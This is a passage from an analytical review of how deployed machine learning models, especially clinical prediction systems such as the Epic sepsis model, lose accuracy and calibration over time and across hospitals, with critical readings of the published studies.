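Gardner and colleagues also found that the gap closely tracked how much the frequency of the outcome had changed. Some of this could be arithmetic. If kidney injuries rose from 6% to 12% of patients, the never-flagging model from the previous section would lose six points of accuracy, even though it would miss every injury in both cases. Benchmarks that report only accuracy can't separate this effect from a loss of ranking or calibration.

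Researchers have designed many training methods to prevent these losses, but the results are poor. Koh and colleagues tried three of them and saw a clear improvement only in detecting toxic comments, where accuracy for the worst group rose from 56% to as much as 70%. None of the 13 methods that Yao and colleagues tested closed the gap that opens over time. In TableShift, some methods shrank the gap, but partly by lowering accuracy before the shift, which doesn't improve accuracy after it.

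### Old models or harder data

A model's score can fall because the model is outdated or because the later cases are harder, in which case a newly trained model would score lower on them too. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting heads of wheat in photographs. Some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are hard to tell apart however much local data a model is trained on. Where the researchers had enough data, they therefore preferred to compare an old model with one trained partly on data from the new conditions. Wild-Time compares scores on later years with scores on the training years, which does not separate the two causes.

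Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, proposed a way to separate them. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy at time τ of a model trained on data from time t. They calculate

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

which is the old model's accuracy as a share of what a model trained on the later data achieves. They cap it at 1 in case the old model does better.

The clearest example comes from the yearbook portraits, where the task is to classify a student as male or female. Around 1970, one model was 99% accurate on the period it had trained on and 77% accurate on the following years. Averaged over those later years, its accuracy was about 90% of that of retrained models, which implies that the retrained models were about 86% accurate. So roughly 13 of the 22 points would have been lost even with retraining, and about 9 were due to the model's age.

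This ratio somewhat overstates how well the old model held up, because random guessing would give 50% accuracy on this task, or 58% of what the retrained models achieved. Measured from that baseline, the old model kept about three-quarters of the retrained models' advantage, rather than nine-tenths. A model trained on a single later year may also have too few examples to perform as well as possible, and its weakness could be wrongly blamed on the data.

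The models' age mattered more on satellite images than on the portraits. With standard training, old models kept on average about 75% of the accuracy of retrained ones, compared with 97% on the portraits. Guessing adds little to the satellite accuracies because there are 62 kinds of land use to choose from. Harder data therefore explain a good part of the loss on the portraits but much less of it on the satellite images. A provider would have to compare old and retrained models on its own task to know how much of its loss comes from harder data.

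Iovine and colleagues also define a "stability horizon", the longest time after training at which g is still above a chosen threshold. This is about the closest thing in the experimental literature to a formula for an expected lifetime. For one method on the satellite images, the average horizon was 5.1 years. But they set the threshold at 0.6, so a model could lose 40% of the achievable accuracy and still count as stable. A stricter threshold could only shorten the horizon. The formula also counts the years a model spends below the threshold if it later recovers. Since the calculation needs models trained on data from each later year, a provider can do it only in hindsight. It could use the horizons of earlier models as a guide for a new one if it expects conditions to change at a similar pace.

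### Whether the best model stays the best

Models that score higher before a shift usually score higher after it. Recht and colleagues found that models ranked in almost the same order on their old and new pictures. Across the 15 TableShift tasks and 19 types of model, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.81, though part of that is probably because some tasks are easier than others under any conditions. If this pattern held everywhere, buyers could choose the model with the best test score and expect it to remain the best after a shift, even if the score overstated its later accuracy.

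The underspecified models in the previous section are an exception, because they had nearly equal test scores but their performance diverged under new conditions. Another exception is the satellite experiment by Iovine and colleagues. The method with the highest accuracy in its training period dropped from 32.8% to 21.3% on later years, while another method dropped only from 32.5% to 27.1%.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, studied the question in most detail. They trained models on all data up to a given date, tested them on every later period, and repeated this for each possible date. Their three datasets were yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and research preprints from 2000 to 2025. They compared networks trained on the task itself with frozen pretrained encoders, which are models that others have trained on large collections of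 images or text. They left these encoders unchanged and trained only a small final layer on top.

They concluded that the models with the best initial scores degrade fastest, while pretrained encoders are less accurate but steadier. On the portraits, this is true when losses are measured in percentage points. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, lost the most. But they also started furthest above the 50% that guessing would give, and no model can be expected to fall much below that level. The last column of the table therefore divides each loss by the model's initial margin over guessing.

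| Model (yearbook portraits) | Accuracy at end of training period | Average accuracy on later years | Points lost | Share of margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP-B32, frozen | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 39% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |
| Smallest simple network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |

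By this measure, eight of the nine frozen encoders held up worse than the convolutional networks. The averages also include models trained on only the first few years of portraits, which had learned very little. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost more accuracy even in percentage points (21.4, compared with 16.7 for the convolutional networks), and they were less accurate on later portraits (67.2% compared with 80.3%).

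The year of training mattered as much as the type of model. Convolutional networks trained up to 1978 were 5.3 points more accurate on later years than on 1978, so performance does not always decline as a model ages. This fits with Iovine and colleagues' finding that portraits from around 1970 onwards were unusually hard to classify.

The text results are mixed. On Amazon reviews, recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had the lowest error at first and lost the most performance over time, but on average they still predicted later reviews better than most of the alternatives. The exception was models trained only on the first half of 2014, where networks that ignored word order overtook the recurrent ones. On preprints, nearly every model lost only 2.5 to 3.7 points of AUROC. DeBERTa-v3, a frozen language encoder, was the steadiest model on reviews but the second least steady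 on preprints, where it lost 6.5 points, so it is hard to generalize about which encoders are durable.

Replays that use pretrained models can also understate performance loss. All the text models trained for these tasks relied on RoBERTa, an encoder published in 2019, so a model "trained up to 2008" had benefited from text written long after 2008. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the preprint models lost so little performance because RoBERTa's training had already covered the later vocabulary. A model released today cannot have been trained on next year's papers, so its loss could be larger. The encoders were also small, with at most 184 million parameters, so the study provides little evidence on whether today's much larger general-purpose models have narrowed the gap.

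### Where the 91% figure comes from

The often-cited claim that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time comes from a replay by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, daily closing prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, and two weather series from Basel. They trained four standard kinds of model on each dataset: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. Of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, 91% showed degradation.

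The procedure was careful in several ways. They trained each model on one year of data ending on a random date, tested it a random number of days later, and repeated this thousands of times. The measure was the ratio

E = MSE(t₀ + d) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ is the training date and d is the model's age in days. A ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. They kept only combinations that predicted well at first and datasets without gaps or abrupt changes, so the models had a fair chance of holding up.

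The paper gives no threshold for counting a combination as degraded. In one of its charts, a model counts as accurate until its error doubles, but Vela and colleagues don't connect that limit to the 91%. The 91% could therefore include combinations whose error grew only slightly. It also covers only models that predict a quantity, such as minutes of delay, not the classifiers and risk scores that cause most concern in medicine.

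The 128 combinations are also not a representative sample of AI systems in use. Airports account for 60 of them, stocks for 44 and hospital waiting times for 16. Airports share airlines and storms, so a bad year at one is likely to be a bad year at others. For stocks, if a share price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, the squared error in dollars quadruples. The ratio would then show severe degradation in a model that was as good as before. The experiment also never compares an old model with a retrained one at the same date, so a rise in error could come from the model ageing or from the data becoming harder to predict.

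A linear model of Basel weather kept roughly the same error for several years, while a neural network trained on the same data did well for about a year and then broke down. At least one model of hospital waiting times also stayed stable, despite outliers and a downward trend in the data. So drift in the data did not reliably predict a loss of performance, and a lifetime estimated for one model could be badly wrong for another doing the same job.

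Some errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even for waits of less than an hour. A provider that tested such a model exactly twelve months after training might see no problem, because the errors would have risen and fallen again by then. In other cases the median error stayed low while the spread of errors widened, so predictions became less dependable.

### Replays on patient records

Wild-Time includes two tasks based on MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital patient records. One model predicts death in hospital and the other predicts readmission within 15 days. Both use only diagnosis and treatment codes. In the standard test, they are trained on patients from 2008–2013 and tested on later ones. To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV gives admission dates only as three-year ranges, so the benchmark can show that performance differs between periods, but not when a loss began precisely enough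 to link it to a new treatment or coding rule.

A more recent replay used language models, which must handle changes in how doctors write. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* trained models to find neck fractures in radiology reports from 2017 and scored them on reports from 2018 to 2022. Over that time, patients' ages, the frequency of fractures, the length and vocabulary of reports, and the software versions changed. The score was F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1.

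With ordinary fine-tuning, a model with about one billion parameters averaged 0.615 across 90-day windows (standard deviation 0.100), and a version with about four billion averaged 0.871 (standard deviation 0.062). A training method that used the reports' concluding summaries raised the averages to 0.750 and 0.893 and reduced the variation for both. These results are encouraging for larger models and better training, but the standard deviations measure variation between windows, not decline since 2017. Some of that variation may be chance if a 90-day window contains only a few fractures.

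Wild-Time selects gradual changes, but some changes are sudden. Koh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues in which model performance dropped when a hospital switched electronic record systems. Hospitals usually know the date of such a switch well in advance, so they could retest the model on the new system or turn it off for a few weeks. Replaying stored data through an unchanged model captures the drop in performance but not the effect of these precautions.

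## Deployed systems followed over time

A replay uses records as they look years later, after late laboratory results have arrived and staff have filled in missing entries. A deployed system has only the data available at the time of each prediction. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four clinical systems using the inputs they had when they made each prediction. The systems ran in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, and nobody retrained them or changed their inputs, decision thresholds or purpose in that time.

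System A predicts which hospital patients will need intensive care within 24 hours. System B warns of sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. System C supports diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics. System D uses measurements from CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days. The number of predictions ranged from 68,000 for System D to 1.24 million for System A.

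| System | AUROC before release | AUROC, first six months | AUROC afterwards | Slope before release | Slope, first six months | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

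All four systems had lower AUROCs and calibration slopes in the later period than before release. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration deteriorates earlier and more consistently than ranking, which fits Systems A and B well. In the first six months, their AUROCs fell by only 0.01, which could easily be chance, but their slopes fell by 0.13, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed this loss of calibration.

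System D's AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, the largest early loss of the four systems, while its calibration slope stayed closest to 1. By the later period, its AUROC had fallen by 0.07, about a fifth of its original margin over chance. A hospital that monitored only the slope would have ranked System D best of the four, so calibration does not always fail first, even within this study.

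The calibration intercepts also fell, to between −0.17 and −0.41 in the later period. Kopanitsa does not report whether they were estimated with the slope fixed at 1, as researchers usually do, or together with the slope. If the slope was fixed, System A's intercept of −0.36 means that it overstated risk on average, with the actual odds about 30% lower than predicted. If the intercept and slope were estimated together, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 41%, but one with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. System A would then have overstated the risk of a few very sick patients and understated it for most of the others, which is arguably the more dangerous error in a system meant to catch deterioration.

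Kopanitsa is the paper's only author, and outsiders can't easily check the findings because access to the data is restricted and the paper does not name the systems or their suppliers. Kopanitsa describes the work as a conceptual and methodological contribution and warns against treating its rates of decline as universal.

### Losses at release and losses over time

Kopanitsa repeated the analysis with the early period set at three and at nine months. Averaged across the four systems, the slope was 0.08 below its pre-release value over the first three months, 0.11 below over the first six, and 0.14 below over the first nine.

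The average loss grew much more slowly than it would have if the systems had started at their pre-release slope and declined steadily. In that case, it should have doubled between the three-month and six-month figures and tripled by nine months. A steady decline fits these three figures only if the slope was already about 0.05 lower at release and then fell by about 0.02 a month. This estimate is rough, because the figures are rounded and each has a margin of error of about 0.03 or 0.04, but it suggests that nearly half of the loss in the first six months was there from the start or appeared within weeks.

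One plausible cause of this initial loss is that the pre-release test data were more complete than the data the systems received in use. A hospital that waited a year for its first check would have used a system with reduced performance for that whole year.

The decline also seems to have slowed. At 0.02 a month, the average loss in the later period would have been about 0.3 or more, but it was 0.23. Extending the trend from the first few months would therefore have underestimated the lifetime.

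### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa compared each system's calibration slope over time with several possible causes of its decline. On a standardised scale where 0 means no association, the coefficients for missing inputs ran from −0.42 for System A to −0.21 for System D, and those for late data ran from −0.35 to −0.08. The coefficients for patient demographics were all between −0.06 and −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Changes in outcome prevalence had a modest association with the slope in Systems A and B and no clear association in the other two.

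The kidney model can illustrate how missing data might do this. Suppose it was trained on records in which a missing creatinine result (a blood test of kidney function) usually meant that doctors had seen no reason to order the test. If the laboratory becomes slower, results will also be missing for patients whose doctors were worried enough to order it. The model then gives some of its sickest patients low risk estimates, although the patients are no different from last year's. In Systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often were of this kind: recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not yet completed.

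This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is only correlational. Missing data, late data and miscalibration all increased over the same months, so they would be correlated even if the data problems did not cause the miscalibration. Kopanitsa's combined analysis of the four systems includes a term for time, which removes a steady trend but not an uneven one. Kopanitsa mentions no such term for the separate analyses that produced the coefficients above. Kopanitsa also found that changes in missing and late data tended to come before changes in calibration, which is consistent with a causal effect, but two steadily worsening measures could produce the same result.

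The association with demographics may be weak because demographics hardly changed. If the average age of patients varied by only a few months during the study, the data cannot show what an influx of much older patients would do. Kopanitsa accepts that population change could still matter despite this finding. Treatment is another possible explanation, since Systems A and B, the two that prompt staff to step in, lost the most calibration.

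The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, provides firmer evidence that data handling can disable a system, because its staff traced individual failures to their causes. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms developed in-house. Two of them went from processing scans every week to processing none. The first failed because someone had changed the description attached to a type of brain scan, so the software that directs scans to algorithms no longer recognised it. The second, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, was cut off by a change in the clinic's technical architecture. The clinic updated the routing rules for the first algorithm and retired the second, because it already had an alternative.

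Neither algorithm had become less accurate, so an AUROC calculated from their past predictions would not have shown the problem. A weekly email with the number of scans processed was enough to reveal it. Partial failures of the kind Kopanitsa describes are harder to spot because the system keeps producing predictions.

### Calculating an expected lifetime

Suppose the provider of each system had to state its expected lifetime without maintenance, defined as the time until performance crossed some limit. The table applies four possible limits to Kopanitsa's figures.

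| Lifetime ends when | Ends in first six months | Ends later | Still within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope is below 0.80 | None | A, B | C, D |
| Slope is below 0.90 | A, B | C, D | None |
| AUROC is below 0.80 | B | A, D | C |
| AUROC is more than 0.02 below its pre-release value | D | A, B | C |

System D outlasts Systems A and B if the limit is a slope of 0.80, but it is the first to expire if the limit is a fall in AUROC. System B does badly under an absolute AUROC limit partly because its AUROC started at exactly 0.80. Raising the slope limit from 0.80 to 0.90 shortens every system's lifetime. So a provider that states a lifetime of "two years" gives the hospital very little information unless it also names the measure and the limit.

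Statistical uncertainty also makes it hard to tell when a system has crossed the limit. System B's AUROC in the first six months was 0.79, below the limit of 0.80, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 0.81, so the true value may not have been below it. The interval for System C's later slope, 0.78 to 0.92, also includes 0.80. A provider would have to decide whether a lifetime ends when the estimate crosses the limit or only when the whole interval does. Under the second rule, the same system would have a longer lifetime at a small hospital, because the intervals there are wider.

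The limits in the table are arbitrary. Better limits would be based on the decisions a system guides, such as how many needless transfers to intensive care a ward will accept for each necessary one. Kopanitsa did not ask clinicians how much deterioration in performance they would tolerate, and names this as a limitation. The table also can't show exactly when a system crossed a limit, because the published figures are averages over whole periods. For example, System A's average slope of 0.71 over a year or more doesn't show when the slope fell below 0.80.

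### Systems that held steady or improved

Several other teams have reported better results over similar or longer periods. In the largest study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which primary care patients will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. They used the original formula to score more than 5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020.

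No measure of performance changed significantly between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, however, the positive predictive value among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, with much of the change coinciding with the pandemic. Kolla and colleagues call this performance drift, but nearly all of the fall follows from the outcome becoming rarer. The score is a percentile, so it flags about 10% of veterans every year however healthy they are. In 2016 it flagged 48.4% of the veterans who went on to be admitted or die. If it had flagged the same share in 2020, when prevalence had dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%, the positive predictive value would have been

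0.484 × 2.97% / 9.99% = 14.4%,

which is almost exactly what happened. The AUROC was stable too, although the predicted probabilities for the veterans at highest risk were no longer well calibrated. The loss still had consequences, since there were about 18,000 more false positives in 2020 than there would have been at the 2016 rate. But the score had not become noticeably worse at picking out the veterans at highest risk. Retraining it without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift, as one would expect if prevalence was the main cause.

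Outside medicine, the US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a points-based tool called PATTERN to estimate whether people will be rearrested or return to its custody after release. The score affects how quickly prisoners can earn time credits towards early release. Federal law requires the tool's annual review. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year and reports AUROCs of 0.745 to 0.776, depending on the type of reoffending and the length of follow-up. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported 0.75 to 0.79 for earlier groups.

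The ranking therefore held up well, but the tool still overstated the risk of general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, as it had in earlier groups and in an earlier version. An AUROC that stays the same from year to year does not rule out a problem that was there from the start. The first annual review had also found errors in how the tool's items were scored and coded, which led the Department of Justice to rebuild it. Changing conditions did not cause those errors, so a check aimed only at drift could have missed them.

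A deterioration alert developed at a hospital in Wigan, England, does much the same job as System A. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, tested it on three months of admissions and then informally extended the test to eleven months, until September 2025. They found that its performance, measured by precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), remained consistent. The alert produces a unitless score instead of a probability, so its calibration can't be compared with System A's. Eleven months is also a short follow-up, given that System A lost only 0.01 of AUROC in its first six months.

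The longest follow-up of a system in live use is from India, where an algorithm has screened more than 600,000 people with diabetes for eye disease. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), specialists graded 4,537 randomly chosen images taken at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. For severe disease, the algorithm's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. Both figures are high, but they combine all four and a half years, so they don't show whether performance changed over time.

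The sample was in any case too small to show a gradual decline in sensitivity. It contained 146 severe cases, or about eight per quarter, so a single missed case would have lowered a quarter's sensitivity by about 12 percentage points. The combined figure does rule out a collapse, because the algorithm underrated only four severe cases in total. Even if all four had come in the last year, sensitivity for that year would still have been about 88%. The algorithm graded all four as moderate disease, so those patients were still due a referral. The accuracy figures exclude images that the algorithm classed as too poor to grade, which made up 21% of the sample, and images on which the three specialists could not agree.

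*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mammography system in Moscow improved over 22 months of monthly monitoring, from March 2021 to December 2022, on scans from 112 clinics and hospitals. The share of scans with no result or an incomplete one fell from 9.0% to 1.0%. Expert radiologists, working one at a time, also reviewed a random sample of results each month. They began scoring the results numerically in 2022, and the score rose from 63.4% to 72.0%. A change of expert could account for some of that increase.

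The paper reports a rise in AUROC from 0.73 to 0.91, measured on a fixed set of 100 mammograms rather than in live use. The testers required an AUROC of at least 0.81 before connecting a system to the clinics, so part of the gain presumably came before live monitoring began. The developer also kept updating the system in response to feedback. The Moscow results are therefore encouraging for supervised systems that are updated, but they are not evidence that a locked model keeps its performance.

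### Comparing the results

The length of follow-up doesn't explain why some systems did better than others. The veterans' score ranked people about as well after four years as at the start, while System D was already ranking less well in its first six months. The kind of input may matter more. The veterans' score and the prison tool rely heavily on a person's history, such as past hospital stays or convictions, which laboratory delays and unfinished forms don't affect. Systems A and B instead depend on measurements from the past few hours.

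Three of the studies, including the Wigan team's, relied on stored records instead of following a live system. Kolla and colleagues recalculated the veterans' scores from a data warehouse, and the stable years from 2016 to 2018 came before the score went into use in January 2019. The National Institute of Justice also calculated its scores afterwards, for people who had left prison before the bureau adopted the current version of the tool in 2022. These studies are good evidence that the relation between people's records and their outcomes stayed much the same, but they could easily miss the late and missing inputs that Kopanitsa observed. The Indian and Moscow studies followed live systems, but one reports no trend and the other concerns a system that kept changing.

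So the evidence of stability is weaker than it first appears. The main evidence of decline in unchanged live systems is one study of four systems, which is not enough to show how common losses are. Kopanitsa suggests that fragility after release can be a structural property of clinical AI. *High Time for Pathology AI* takes a view that is safer on present evidence, describing declining performance as a risk that is neither universal nor inevitable.

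None of these teams drew a random sample of deployed systems. Kopanitsa excluded any system that the organisation had retrained or whose threshold it had changed, and doesn't report how many there were. The four that remained would be better than average if the organisation had retrained the systems that were failing, but could be worse if it had retrained the ones it looked after most carefully. The other studies probably lean towards good results, because people who had built the systems took part in the studies from Wigan, India, Moscow and the Mayo Clinic. Hospitals that never check their systems are also missing from this evidence.

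Measuring a model's accuracy also does not show whether the model still helps anyone. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that a model can stay accurate while clinicians stop acting on its alerts. It can also become less accurate without doing harm if clinicians already disregard the predictions that have gone wrong. Deaths and lengths of stay are closer measures of benefit, but tracking them without a comparison group cannot show whether the model caused a change.

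Even a measure of care can look steady while what it means changes. The Veterans Health Administration uses its score to track what share of high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Kolla and colleagues calculated a version of this measure and found that it barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who received that care, the share who survived 90 days without a hospital admission rose from 61% to 69%.

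## Systems moved to new places and new users

Measuring how much performance a system loses when it moves to a new site requires scoring it at both the old and new sites, with the same definition of the outcome and the same rules for which predictions count. Published comparisons rarely do this, which makes the best-known case, a sepsis alert used in hundreds of American hospitals, much harder to interpret.

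### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital sets the score that triggers an alert to staff. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

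*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

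The definition of sepsis changed along with the hospital, so the move may not explain all of this large apparent loss. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that Epic had counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

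The choice of which predictions to count matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the same model in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
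| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last two AUROCs came up earlier, in the discussion of shortcuts. The first is higher than anything in Epic's reported range, so the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 can't be taken as the loss from moving the model to Michigan. The move may have caused very little of it. To find out, someone would have to apply Michigan's rules to the three health systems that supplied Epic's data.

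The Michigan results still count against the alert, because a warning is of little use after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The alert may perform poorly partly because early sepsis is hard to predict. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction.

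Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement to Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). It said the researchers had not done the required local tuning and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients. The threshold doesn't explain much of the poor performance. Michigan's own operations committee had picked it from within Epic's recommended range, and the AUROC doesn't depend on it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but could not have caught more than 33% of cases. The point about tuning is more reasonable, although it also means that a buyer could learn little from Epic's published AUROC about how the model would perform before tuning.

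Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also argued the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The Michigan team used the same 183 patients as evidence against the model, because they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. Both are fair descriptions. The model flagged about 38 stays for each of those patients, and whether that is worth it depends on how much work an alert causes and how much patients benefit from earlier treatment.

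The 2021 study compared the model's performance at one hospital with the developer's figures, not earlier years with later ones, so it did not measure drift. Some later accounts nevertheless present the case as an example of drift. Fosset and colleagues describe a model whose performance declined substantially over time and which identified only 7% of sepsis cases. That 7% is the share of cases that the model flagged and that clinicians had not treated promptly. The model flagged 33% of cases in total.

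### Why hospitals get different results

Studies that apply one definition at several sites give better evidence that the hospital matters. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a 2023 research letter by Lyons and colleagues on more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals. The original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the three factors, since hospitals that treat the sickest patients tend to have more of all three.

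Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also ran the original model silently at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 under a single definition of sepsis. The same product could therefore have performed far worse at one hospital than at another, and differences in how sepsis was defined would not explain the gap.

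Some of that spread may come from which patients each evaluation includes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a later version of the model at nine hospitals in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only about 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, so including many such visits raises a hospital's AUROC even if the model is no better at the harder cases.

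A hospital that compares its own AUROC with a provider's therefore needs to know which patients the provider included and how it defined the outcome. Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 from the same predictions, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

Epic sells a separate sepsis model for children. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of this model on 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York facilities. The model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases, with a positive predictive value of 3%. It was less sensitive in smaller community hospitals than in specialist centres, so high-acuity hospitals are not always where these models do worst.

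### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a new sepsis model for adults in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can refit it using data from their own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

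The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study all tuned the new model locally before switching it on. It outperformed the old model at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the local results supported the developer's figures, as one would hope when both sides define the outcome the same way.

The model still behaved very differently from place to place. The table gives the results at a threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases with a usable model score.

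| Health system | Median stay, days | AUROC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases without a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.9 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 1.25 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.2 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.2 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The two systems with the shortest stays had the highest AUROCs, which is consistent with the point about easy comparisons. But Oregon had the highest positive predictive value, largely because sepsis was most common there. The site where the model worked best therefore depends on whether the measure is AUROC or the share of alerts that are false.

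The thresholds differ so much that copying another hospital's setting would be a mistake. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan, perhaps far fewer.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting these patients as missed lowers the sensitivity at this threshold from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The difference comes from how quickly each hospital can draw and process blood, which a provider cannot learn from the model.

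The new model's alerts were live and could have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed, which is some reassurance. Silent tests, in which staff never see the scores, avoid this problem and gave similar results. The AUROC of 0.89 in Massachusetts came from a silent test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.86 from silent testing at three Tufts hospitals near Boston.

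The Tufts hospitals used the model without local tuning. Their result is well within the range of the tuned sites, so it isn't clear how much tuning adds. None of these studies reports a comparison of the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, which a hospital would need to decide whether tuning is worth the effort.

The AUROC of 0.86 uses each patient's highest score, but clinicians receive alerts throughout a stay. Tuttle and colleagues' main finding is that when they scored each hour's prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Counted by patient, there were six false alerts for every true one.

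Other teams reported higher figures for individual predictions, with 0.84 in Massachusetts over eight hours and 0.75 to 0.85 at Wong and colleagues' sites over twelve. The calculations differ, so these higher figures don't show that local tuning helped. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results. Pooling all hours can raise a model's measured performance because high scores and sepsis are both concentrated soon after arrival, a pattern staff already know.

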